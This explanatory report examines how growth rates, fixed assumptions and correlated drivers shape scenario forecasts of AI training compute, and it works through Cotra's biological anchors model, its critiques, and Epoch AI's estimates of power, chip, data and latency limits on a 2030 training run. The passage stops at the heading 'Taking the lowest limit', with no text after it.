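# How scenario design structures published forecasts of frontier AI compute and capability

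## How a scenario forecast is built

A forecast of AI compute estimates how much computation developers will use to train AI models in some future year, and a forecast of AI capability estimates what those models will be able to do. In most published forecasts, the forecaster takes a recent measurement, picks a yearly growth rate and carries the measurement forward at that rate. If the right rate is uncertain, the forecaster repeats the calculation with a lower and a higher rate and publishes the results as low, reference and high scenarios. Because growth compounds, a modest difference in the rate becomes a large difference in the result within a decade. Readers comparing two forecasts therefore learn more from the growth rates than from the headline numbers.

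### What forecasters count

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a data centre. Forecasters also state this capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. Large numbers are written with powers of ten, so 3e26 means 3 followed by 26 zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

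Developers also find better methods, which reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. This yearly reduction is called algorithmic progress. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates it at about 3x a year, with a confidence interval from 2x to 6x. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by accumulated algorithmic progress. At 3x a year, a training run of 3e26 FLOP next year is equivalent to one of 9e26 FLOP with this year's methods.

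Compute is an input to AI capability. Many forecasters now measure capability itself by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need to do the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measurements. Forecasting time horizon from compute requires a further assumption about how the two are related, and that assumption is often the weakest part of the forecast.

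### Scenarios, point forecasts and intervals

A point forecast is a single value, while a prediction interval is a range that the forecaster expects to contain the outcome with a stated probability. A scenario is a path that follows from stated assumptions, and it may have no probability attached. Even the reference scenario, to which the others are compared, need not be the one the forecaster considers most likely.

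Tables can obscure the difference between a scenario and a probability estimate. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, estimated how many AI systems will have traits, such as stable goals and a coherent personality, that make them candidates for moral consideration. He derived a probability distribution from likely uses, with a median of 253 million such systems in 2035 and a 97.5th percentile of 20 billion. He also derived scenarios from the supply of chips, with 532 million in a moderate case and 13.8 billion in an optimistic one. One table lists all four figures in adjacent columns, which makes the two high ones look comparable. But Shiller assigned no probability to the 13.8 billion, and he advises against giving any single compute scenario much weight. He got the 20 billion by adding up the 97.5th percentiles of the separate uses, and that sum is the 97.5th percentile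 of the total only if all the uses reach their high values together.

A scenario can be useful without a probability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review whose first draft came mainly from language models, advises planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios. It compares this to defence planning, where planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. However, nobody can score such a scenario afterwards, whereas 90% intervals that miss half the time show that a forecaster was overconfident.

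### The growth formula

The calculation behind most of these paths is short:

value after T years = starting value × g^T

Here g is the yearly growth factor, so g = 4 means the quantity quadruples every year. The doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln g. The stable-rate assumption is that g stays the same every year.

For training compute, g is itself a product:

g = growth in spending × growth in computing power per dollar × growth in training duration × growth in the share given to one model

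Spending here means a developer's yearly budget for computing capacity, not the cost of a single training run. That cost already includes the duration and the share, so using it in the formula would count them twice.

Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending. According to findings on its *AI scaling* page, Anthropic's spending on compute grows 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar improves far more slowly, at about 1.35x a year.

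Training duration has grown by about 1.4x a year since 2020, but Epoch AI does not expect this growth to last. A developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. At recent rates of progress, a run longer than about nine months is outperformed by one that starts later and finishes at the same time. The trend reaches nine months around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029.

The share given to one model can't exceed 100%. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that final training runs account for a minority of spending on compute for research and development, so the share has room to rise, but it may well be falling. Annual growth of 3x in spending, 1.35x in compute per dollar and 1.4x in training duration multiplies to 5.7x, while frontier training compute has grown 4 to 5x a year. A shrinking share would explain the gap, although the measurements cover different periods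 and companies.

### From growth rates to a ratio

Take two scenarios with the same starting value and different growth rates. The high-to-low ratio, the high scenario's value divided by the low scenario's value in the same year, is

ratio = (g_high / g_low)^T

and taking logarithms gives

ln(ratio) = T × ln(g_high / g_low)

The starting value cancels out of the ratio, whose logarithm grows in proportion to T. Scenarios that differ by a factor of 5 after nine years will therefore differ by a factor of 25 after eighteen.

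*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) uses the formula with almost nothing added. This single-author preprint from May 2026 concerns how much machine computation a civilisation could run on its energy supply, and one part projects the largest training run from 3e26 FLOP in 2026 to 2035. In the Current scenario, compute grows 3.51x a year, the slope of a line through twelve frontier models released since 2012. In the Better scenario, it grows 4.2x a year, a rate that Sevilla and colleagues published in 2022. Over nine years, compute grows by a factor of about 81,000 in Current and 407,000 in Better, which puts the 2035 runs at 2.4e31 and 1.2e32 FLOP. The 20% difference in the yearly growth factor makes the Better result about 5 times as large, since (4.2 / 3.51)^9 is about 5.

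The starting value looks low, because Epoch AI estimates the training compute of Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, at about 5e26 FLOP. Correcting the starting value would raise both results by the same factor and leave the ratio between them at 5.

The lower slope deserves more suspicion because, as Sharma warns, it is sensitive to a single model. The language model BERT-Large used unusually little compute for its date, and leaving it out moves the slope up toward 4.2x. That direction is a little odd, because removing a low point raises the fitted slope only if the point is later than the average date of the series. BERT-Large dates from 2018, so Sharma's remark can hold only if the average date of the twelve models is earlier than that. Either way, the distance between the two scenarios depends partly on whether one model is included, so it is a poor measure of how uncertain the future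 is.

Even with better data, the estimated growth rate depends on which systems are counted. Epoch AI found that frontier compute has grown 4.2x a year since 2018 excluding two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and 3.3x a year including them. Over nine years, projections at those two rates differ by almost a factor of 9, which is more than the difference between Sharma's two scenarios.

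In Sharma's third scenario, Optimistic, compute grows 10x a year to 3e35 FLOP. Sharma calls it a stress test because of the energy it would take. At Sharma's figure for present efficiency, 1e12 FLOP per joule, one run of that size would need nearly 500 times the primary energy the world uses in a year. Sharma then allows the energy for training to grow between 100 and 1,000 times by 2035. Chips would still have to become a million to ten million times more efficient, which would bring them close to the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics permits for erasing a bit of information at a given temperature. Elsewhere in the paper, Sharma pairs the same scenario with only a thousandfold gain in efficiency, so the energy for training would have to grow a millionfold and one run would take about half of the world's present yearly supply. A high-to-low ratio should exclude this scenario because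 Sharma considers it out of reach. Including it would raise the ratio from 5 to about 12,000.

### Which driver makes the spread

A driver is an input whose value or growth rate changes the forecast. When scenarios differ in several drivers, logarithms show how much each one contributes to the difference between their forecasts. In an invented example covering five years, spending grows 1.5x a year in the low scenario and 3x in the high one, while chip efficiency (computing power per dollar) grows 1.3x and 1.5x a year, respectively.

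| Driver (invented numbers) | Low | High | Ratio after 5 years | ln(ratio) | Share of log spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.5x | 3x | 32 | 3.47 | 83% |
| Chip efficiency | 1.3x | 1.5x | 2.05 | 0.72 | 17% |
| Both | 1.95x | 4.5x | 65 | 4.18 | 100% |

Because the ratios multiply, their logarithms add, so only the logarithms can be meaningfully divided into shares. Spending accounts for about 83% of the logarithmic spread. That share would be the same after ten years, because both logarithms grow in proportion to time, T.

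Epoch AI used the same arithmetic to divide up past growth. It found that the number of chips in a frontier training run grew 1.69x a year, training time 1.53x and the speed of each chip 1.41x. It divided the logarithm of each rate by the sum of the three logarithms, which attributed about 40% of the growth to more chips and about a third to longer training. However, a factor that drives growth doesn't necessarily contribute to the spread between scenarios. If a forecaster assumes that the number of chips grows 1.69x a year in every scenario, compute rises a lot in all of them, but none of the spread comes from the number of chips.

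A fixed assumption is an input with the same value in every scenario. However uncertain it is, it doesn't change the ratio between the high and low scenarios, because it multiplies both equally. If the invented example is extended to effective compute, with algorithmic progress fixed at 3x a year, both scenarios gain a factor of 243 over five years and the ratio stays at 65. If algorithmic progress is instead 2x a year in the low scenario and 6x in the high one, the ends of Epoch AI's interval, it adds its own ratio of 243, and the total ratio rises to about 16,000. The narrower forecast omitted the uncertainty in algorithmic progress, the most uncertain of its three drivers.

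Sharma's projection has a hidden assumption of this sort, because both fitted rates continue a trend that came partly from longer training runs. If training runs stop getting longer in 2027 and developers do not compensate with more chips, annual growth will be lower by a factor of about 1.4 for the next eight years. Both results for 2035 would then be lower by a factor of about 15, which is three times the factor by which they differ from each other.

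### When drivers move together

Analysts often test a forecast by changing one driver while holding the others at their reference values. This works if the drivers are independent. But suppose buyers respond to better chips by buying more of them, so that (again with invented numbers) spending grows 2x a year when chip efficiency grows 1.3x, and 2.5x when efficiency grows 1.5x. Changing only chip efficiency raises the forecast by a factor of about 2 over five years, while including the extra spending raises it by a factor of about 6. The one-at-a-time test misses most of the effect because it assumes better chips would leave spending unchanged.

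Shiller expects stronger demand for digital minds to raise both the share of the world's compute that they receive and the amount that companies spend on processors. A forecaster who varies only one of these at a time will miss the combined effect of a change in demand.

How a pair of low and high scenarios compares with a prediction interval also depends on the correlation between drivers. Suppose the invented ranges for spending and chip efficiency in the table are 90% intervals, each with a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. If the two drivers are independent, the widths combine as √(3.47² + 0.72²) = 3.54, and the 90% interval for the product spans a factor of 34. Setting both drivers low and then both high gives a factor of 65, which is correct only if the drivers always rise and fall together. The gap grows with more drivers, so a forecaster who sets six inputs low and then all six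 high has usually produced a range far wider than the confidence in any one of them would justify.

### Constant and tapering growth

The size of the economy would limit constant growth in compute spending fairly soon. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. Tripling every year for five more years would bring that to nearly $10 trillion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) points out that sustaining recent growth in compute takes exponentially rising amounts of capital, and that the largest developers already plan to spend far more than they earn. Growth in newly added computing capacity has also slowed, from roughly 6x a year in 2023 to about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

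The alternative is tapering growth, in which g falls over time and the forecaster multiplies by a different factor each year. Shiller built five scenarios like this for the world's total stock of AI chips, measured in FLOP/s at peak performance. This is a measure of installed capacity, not of any training run. The last column shows the highest scenario divided by the lowest.

| Year | Highly conservative | Rather conservative | Moderate | Rather optimistic | Highly optimistic | High-to-low ratio |
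|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.30e22 | 1.30e22 | 1.30e22 | 1.30e22 | 1.30e22 | 1 |
| 2030 | 7.80e22 | 2.67e23 | 6.16e23 | 7.11e23 | 1.06e24 | 14 |
| 2035 | 1.01e23 | 8.25e23 | 7.45e24 | 1.93e25 | 2.73e25 | 270 |
| 2040 | 1.03e23 | 1.44e24 | 2.32e25 | 1.58e26 | 5.03e26 | 4,900 |
| 2045 | 1.03e23 | 1.89e24 | 3.13e25 | 3.49e26 | 2.37e27 | 23,000 |
| 2050 | 1.03e23 | 1.99e24 | 3.25e25 | 3.97e26 | 3.11e27 | 30,000 |

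In the Moderate scenario, capacity grows about 2.2x a year until 2030, then 1.6x, then 1.3x, and hardly grows after 2045. If the first rate had held for all 25 years, the 2050 value would be about 100,000 times larger. Some of the early growth is an artefact, because Shiller starts from a single year's output of chips and leaves out the stock from earlier years. Even the Highly conservative scenario, in which production never rises, therefore has a sixfold increase in capacity by 2030.

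The ratio grows differently from Sharma's. Until 2040 it gains a little more than one order of magnitude every five years, much as it would under constant growth. Then the scenarios level off one after another, and the ratio barely changes between 2045 and 2050. When growth tapers, the date each driver stops growing matters at least as much as how fast it grew before then.

From the lowest scenario to the highest, Shiller raises the final level of yearly spending on chips by a factor of 50 and computing power per dollar by a factor of 512. Chip efficiency therefore supplies about 61% of the log spread and spending 39%, the reverse of the invented five-year example. Spending has less room to grow because a fiftyfold rise already means $5 trillion a year, roughly what the world now spends on information technology.

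Shiller's estimates of digital minds, which he derives from these scenarios, also depend on the share of the world's compute assigned to digital minds. That share is 0.01% in the moderate estimate and 0.1% in the optimistic one, which uses the Rather optimistic compute path. This tenfold difference stays constant while the gap in compute widens. By the same logarithmic method, the share accounts for 94% of the spread between the estimates in 2030, 71% in 2035 and 49% in 2045. Shiller concedes that the boundaries of his range for this share aren't particularly principled, so most of the gap between the two estimates in the first decade comes from guesses about the share.

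Judging by recent data, the scenarios seem to start too slowly. Even under the Highly optimistic scenario's assumptions, newly produced capacity grows about 2x a year in the first six years if spending rises evenly, while Epoch AI has measured 2.5x a year since 2024. In the Moderate scenario, spending on chips reaches about $1 trillion a year by 2032. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that capital spending on AI, which covers more than chips, was already approaching that level.

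## Biological anchors: a 2020 forecast with conservative, central and aggressive settings

Ajeya Cotra (2020) wrote *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a landmark AI forecast, at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. She estimated when a developer could first afford the compute to train transformative AI (TAI), a model whose copies together would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and estimated how much compute it would take to train something comparable. Then she projected how much compute the largest buyer could afford each year and looked for the first year in which that would be enough.

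A summary in *Draft report on AI timelines* explains that the model treats the compute required in a given year as a probability distribution and the compute a developer can afford as a single number. The probability of TAI by 2050 is the share of the distribution that lies below the affordable amount in 2050. Within one run of the model, the whole spread of dates comes from uncertainty about the requirement, because the growth rates of spending, hardware and algorithms are fixed assumptions.

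Ajeya Cotra reran the model with other settings to vary the rates. Her best guess gave a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*. Aggressive settings gave 2040 and conservative ones 2090.

### The compute requirement

Her six anchors are quantities, most of them biological, that might indicate how much compute the training takes. Three of them rest on a formula for a neural network about as powerful as the brain:

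training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much data as a human does in one second. Cotra centred F on 1e16, ten times her central estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a network. Existing networks perform a fairly stable number of operations per parameter, so she divided F by about 30 to get 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. K × P^α is the number of training examples. With α near 0.8, a network with ten times the parameters needs about six times the examples.

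The effective horizon length, H, is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This feedback is almost immediate when a model is learning to predict the next word, but may take months when it must learn how to pick up new skills over several months. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one subjective second to several years plausible. Because training compute is proportional to H, she split the range into short, medium and long horizons.

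The other three anchors use biology more directly. The evolution anchor is the largest, at about 1e41 operations, which is the total if our ancestors' nervous systems together performed 3e24 operations a second for about a billion years.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 1e28 | 5% |
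| Short horizon | Brain-like network, H up to 17 minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, long horizon | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, H up to 12 days | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-like network, H up to 32 years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor predicts | no estimate | 10% |

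The weights are her own judgement. In the last case she assumed that TAI would not arrive this century, so the overall probability by 2100 could not exceed 90%. It came out at 78%. She also cut off the low end of each distribution, because if TAI took only about as much to train as AlphaStar, some company would probably have built it already. AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 1e23 FLOP and $1 million to train. The cut removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

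The weights below and above the medium-horizon anchor each add up to 35%, so the median of the whole distribution is close to that anchor's median, around 3e34 FLOP.

### Spending, hardware and algorithms

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) collects the best-guess inputs for the other side of the comparison. Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025, which meant doubling about every six months from 2020, and then doubles every 2.5 years. The slower rate comes from a guess that in 2040 a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a transformative AI project by drawing on its cash and borrowing against its market value, with perhaps $100 billion going to the final training run. Spending on that run is capped at 1% of the largest economy's GDP, a limit chosen with the Manhattan and Apollo projects in mind.

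In the forecast, the price of computing power halves every 2.5 years, so compute per dollar grows by a factor of 1.32 each year, until it levels off after a millionfold improvement. Cotra said these hardware figures were the most likely to be knowably mistaken, since she had not interviewed any hardware experts.

She based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 and found that the compute needed to match the 2012 network AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for TAI, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for TAI, which nobody has built. In her best guess, the compute requirement halves every two years for the medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors, every three years for the short-horizon and genome anchors,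 and every 3.5 years for the lifetime anchor. She also capped the total reduction, with caps ranging from a factor of 100 for the two anchors that need the least compute to 100,000 for the evolution anchor. She said she spent less time on this component than on any other.

A rough calculation for the medium-horizon anchor shows how the inputs combine. Based on AlphaStar's cost, a dollar bought about 1e17 FLOP in 2020. The price halves twice by 2025, raising that to 4e17, so $1 billion buys 4e26 FLOP. The requirement has fallen from 3e34 to about 5e33 FLOP by then, but it is still 13 million times what $1 billion buys. Higher spending, lower prices and better algorithms together narrow the gap by a factor of about 2.5 a year, leaving a factor of 18 in 2040. Algorithmic savings then reach their limit for this anchor, a 1,000-fold reduction. Spending and price alone take five more years to close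 the gap, so the compute that can be bought matches the requirement in 2045, seven years before the full model's median.

### Which input moves the date most

Changing only the anchor in this calculation gives 2036 for the short horizon and 2056 or later for the long one. This difference of at least twenty years fits her ranking of horizon length as the biggest uncertainty. Spending in 2025 matters much less. Using her conservative value of $300 million instead of $1 billion delays the medium-horizon date by only about two years. Most of the forty years between the best-guess and conservative medians must therefore come from other settings.

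Different growth rates can shift the forecast date as much as different anchors do. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament whose participants included 80 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into the model and kept the original distribution of compute requirements.

| Input | Best guess | Superforecasters |
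|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time of spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of compute price | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Halving time of the requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Probability of affordable TAI by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Median year | 2050 | about 2090 |

The doubling time of spending made the largest difference. Hadshar also ran the model with the most aggressive and most conservative ends of the superforecasters' ranges, which gave probabilities of 32% and 7% by 2050. The superforecasters had forecast spending of $35 million on a single run for 2024, but developers had already exceeded that by 2023, more than a year before the question closed.

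The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but their question concerned only image classification. Lengthening their halving time to 2.7 years, to allow for slower progress on general tasks, barely changed the results because the slow growth in spending and hardware determined the date.

### The 2022 revision

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median to 2040, with a 15% chance of TAI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, thought it more likely that short-horizon training would be enough, and had seen AI progress faster than she expected. Possible regulation and the huge investment required partly offset these reasons for an earlier date. In the rough calculation above, switching from the medium to the short horizon makes the date nine years earlier, so her greater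 confidence in short-horizon training could alone explain most of the change.

She also revised the hardware figures, as Hadshar records. Her 2020 price assumed the V100, an outgoing chip whose successor offered two to three times as much computing power per dollar. Large companies also paid two to three times less than the rental price she had used, and they got about half of a chip's peak speed instead of the third she had assumed. Together these corrections make computing power 6 to 13 times cheaper than she had estimated. But a slump in technology shares made her doubt that anyone would pay for a $1 billion training run by 2025.

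### The fixed rates against the record

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Scott Alexander, Astral Codex Ten, 2026) compares the model's assumed growth rates with measured ones. Its figures come from a 2025 report card by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data to check Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which adds feedback from AI research. According to Alexander, both versions expected effective compute, which combines training compute and algorithmic progress, to grow 3.6x a year. The measured rate was 10.7x, and training compute alone grew 3.6x.

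Most of the error came from algorithmic progress, which was about 1.3x a year in the models and 3x in Epoch AI's estimate. On a logarithmic scale, that difference accounts for 77% of the gap between 3.6x and 10.7x. The remaining factor of about 1.3 a year is roughly what longer training runs added, which neither model included.

Her downward adjustment explains only part of the error in algorithmic progress. A halving every 16 months is 1.7x a year, so even the unadjusted figure from Hernandez and Brown would have been far too low. That figure accounts for about two thirds of the error, again in logarithms. Astral Codex Ten attributes this to the choice of task, because matching AlexNet was easy by then and the obvious improvements had already been made, while harder tasks leave more to gain.

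Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar grows 1.35x a year, almost identical to the 1.32x assumed in the forecast. The projected level of training compute was also close, since Grok 4 took about 5e26 FLOP and the rough calculation for 2025 gave 4e26. But the close match was partly luck, because computing power was much cheaper than Cotra assumed in 2020.

The spending growth rate is the next one likely to prove wrong. In the best guess, spending on the largest training run grows only 1.32x a year from 2025, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's total compute budgets have been growing 4x and 3x. Those rates are compatible only if the largest run's share of the budget shrinks very quickly. The slow spending growth also makes the 3.6x in Alexander's comparison look generous to the 2020 model, whose own rates after 2025 multiply to between 2.1x and 2.5x, depending on the anchor.

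These differences become large when compounded over a decade or more. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 1e23 FLOP to train. If effective compute grows from that level at 3.6x a year, it reaches the medium-horizon anchor's 3e34 FLOP in 2041, and at 10.7x a year it does so in 2031. Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model likewise moved the date from 2043 to 2030.

Astral Codex Ten concludes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the 2020 forecast very close to current expectations. This holds only if the limit on algorithmic savings is also removed. The retrospective doesn't discuss that limit, which mattered as much as the rate of progress. At 3x a year, the medium-horizon anchor reaches its limit of a 1,000-fold saving in a little over six years, by 2026, rather than by 2040 as in the original model. Both dates come before 2045, when the two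 lines meet in the rough calculation, so the faster rate delivers the same total saving earlier and the answer remains 2045.

### How fast algorithms improve

The 3x is uncertain, and newer estimates are mostly higher. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated about 3x a year by measuring how much compute language models need to predict text to a given accuracy. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues used scores on capability benchmarks and got about 6x a year, with a range from 1x to 50x.

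MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, also from December 2025, measures catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the training compute needed to match an earlier model's capability. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The median fitted trend is 16x a year, and the author expects about 20x over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

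The table shows how each rate would change the 2020 forecast if training compute grew 3.6x a year from 1e23 FLOP in 2020 and algorithmic savings had no limit.

| Algorithmic progress per year | What the rate describes | Year that effective compute reaches 3e34 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | Approximate assumption in 2020 | 2037 |
| 3x | Text prediction | 2031 |
| 6x (1x to 50x) | Benchmark capability | 2029 (2041 to 2025) |
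| 16x | Catch-up, median trend | 2027 |
| 60x | Catch-up, headline figure | 2025 |

The range around the 6x estimate covers sixteen years, nearly as much as the choice between the short and long horizons. The last row gives a year that has already passed without TAI, so either the medium-horizon anchor is too low or catch-up progress is the wrong rate to use. There are good reasons to suspect the rate. Once a capability exists, other developers know it is achievable and can often train on the outputs of the model that has it. The forecast is about a capability that no model has reached yet, so developers don't have that help.

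Reasoning models also complicate catch-up estimates because they use extra compute when they answer. Training compute used to be a good proxy for the compute a capability required, but these models can trade one kind of compute for the other, a point raised in the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. A smaller training run may only have shifted some of the compute from training to later use.

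Algorithmic progress may not have a single rate. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most efficiency gains to innovations whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. For small models, algorithms have improved far less than earlier estimates implied. The measured rate also depends on the baseline algorithm, so the same series of models can show exponential progress against one baseline and none against another. If the gains do depend on scale, a forecaster can't multiply compute growth by algorithmic progress as if they were independent, because slower compute growth would also reduce the gains from algorithms.

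Counting individual improvements gives an even lower figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* credits mixture-of-experts designs, which activate only part of a network at a time, with a factor of 2 or 3, and five other well-known changes with less than 1.5x combined. It allows another 2x for tricks that earlier work left out. The product is at most 9x, equal to two years of progress at 3x a year. The count leaves out other kinds of progress, such as methods for handling long texts, so it doesn't refute the higher estimates.

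### Were the anchors arbitrary?

Many critics objected to the anchors themselves, since it's hard to see why the computation performed by ancient worms should help predict when a company will build TAI. Astral Codex Ten recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, rejected the method for this reason and because he expected researchers to find new methods that no steady rate of algorithmic progress would capture. He thought that either deep learning would succeed soon or something better would replace it, and that in both cases TAI would come before the 2050s. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* adds that estimating the compute requirement was the hard part, and that the 2020 forecast got it seriously wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecast, praised the model but replaced the anchors with his own estimate of the requirement.

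Alexander replies that the strange anchors hardly matter, since the highest and lowest cancel out and the result barely changes if only the medium-horizon anchor remains. This follows from the equal weights on either side of that anchor. The extreme anchors therefore had little effect on the median, but that is no reason to think the medium-horizon anchor is right.

He also considers the short-horizon anchor ruled out, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds and are moving into tasks that take hours. This seems to confuse the length of a task with H, which is how long it takes during training to find out whether a change has helped. A model trained on short-horizon problems might still complete long tasks. Developers train language models largely by having them predict the next word, so the models' success at hour-long tasks is, if anything, evidence for the short-horizon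 anchor.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defended the report on different grounds. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he argues that most of Yudkowsky's critique attacks assumptions about how TAI will be developed that the report explicitly doesn't make. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for setting bounds on the date. The original weights fit that use, since Cotra thought it about 80% likely that the long-horizon amount of compute or less would be enough, whichever anchor came closest to the truth.

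As a bound, the forecast is weakest at the early end. Its 10th percentile was 2031 and it gave TAI only an 8% chance before 2030, whereas Astral Codex Ten puts current expectations for human-level AI anywhere from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Assuming algorithmic progress that is too slow delays every anchor at once, and widening the range of anchors doesn't correct for that, even when the requirements already run from 1e28 to 1e41 FLOP. About two years after the report came out, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that the model was overconfident because it used single values for the price of compute and algorithmic efficiency instead of distributions.

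## Epoch AI's forecasts of the largest training run in 2030

Ajeya Cotra derived the compute a developer could afford from forecasts of spending and chip prices. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024), Epoch AI instead extrapolated training compute directly, then looked for physical obstacles that would stop the growth. It started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8e25 FLOP to train. Growth of 4.1x a year for six years multiplies that by about 4,750, which gives a run of 2e29 FLOP in 2030. That is 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4, the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

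Epoch AI concluded that a run of this size would probably be feasible but left open whether anyone would pay for one. The chips would cost about $200 billion for a three-month run, or half as much for a six-month run. The 2e29 figure is therefore an extrapolation that passed a feasibility test, which is a weaker claim than a prediction of what developers will do.

The test treated the growth rate as a fixed assumption. Epoch AI now estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. From the same starting point, growth of 5x a year gives 5.9e29 FLOP in 2030, while 4x gives 1.6e29 and 6x gives 1.8e30. The 2024 figure is near the bottom of that elevenfold range.

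### Four limits on a training run

Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four inputs would allow in 2030. The FLOP ranges in the table are 80% intervals.

| Limit | Available to one run in 2030 | Largest run, FLOP | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 gigawatts (GW) across a US network | 2e28 to 2e30 | 100 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 | 50 |
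| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 | 3,300 |
| Communication delay | Two to nine months | 3e30 to 1e32 | 33 |

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100 chips, which needed 27 megawatts (MW) of capacity including cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI expected a run 5,000 times larger to need only about 200 times as much power, or 6 gigawatts (GW). It expected chips to become four times more energy-efficient by 2030, a switch to less precise 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24.

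A single campus might supply 1 to 5 GW by 2030, so staying on trend would probably mean spreading the run over several sites. Epoch AI estimated the power available to such a network from total US data centre capacity, which was about 40 GW and would reach 90 GW by 2030 at 15% growth a year. Other uses, such as ordinary cloud computing, would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The developer with the most power might have a third of that and use 80% of its share for one run, which gives 8 GW.

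The subtraction also explains why the range around 8 GW is so wide. Epoch AI considered growth of 10% to 30% a year achievable, which would put total capacity in 2030 between 71 and 193 GW. Subtracting the 60 GW for other uses leaves 11 to 133 GW for AI, so a 2.7-fold range in total capacity becomes a 12-fold range in AI capacity. Multiplying by the lowest and highest shares for one run, 16% and 40%, gives about 2 to 53 GW, close to the published 2 to 45 GW. The published 22-fold range in power widens to a 100-fold range in FLOP, largely because the run could last from two to nine months.

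For chips, the uncertainty is how fast production will grow. Epoch AI put growth at 30% to 100% a year, which would multiply output by 5 to 64 over six years. Two manufacturing steps limit production: making high-bandwidth memory, and packaging it together with the processor. In the median case, one developer could use 100 million H100-equivalents for a single training run of 9e29 FLOP.

Data has by far the widest range. Language models learn from tokens, which are words or parts of words, and developers commonly follow the Chinchilla rule of about 20 training tokens for each parameter. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so

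training FLOP = 6 × tokens² / 20

Compute grows with the square of the number of tokens, so a 50-fold uncertainty about tokens becomes a 2,500-fold uncertainty about compute. The number of tokens is so uncertain partly because it isn't clear how much text an image or a second of video is equivalent to. Epoch AI allowed anything from 2 to 290 tokens for each. It left out synthetic data, which AI models generate for training other models. By its rough calculation, synthetic data could remove the data limit but would double the compute needed for a given model.

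Communication delay limits the size of a training run because part of training has to happen in sequence. A model processes its data in batches, and each batch passes through the network layer by layer, with the chips taking a few hundred microseconds per layer to exchange results. Larger models have more layers and train on more batches, so at some size the delays alone would fill the whole training period. Epoch AI estimates that this size is well above what the trend projects for 2030.

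### Taking the lowest limit

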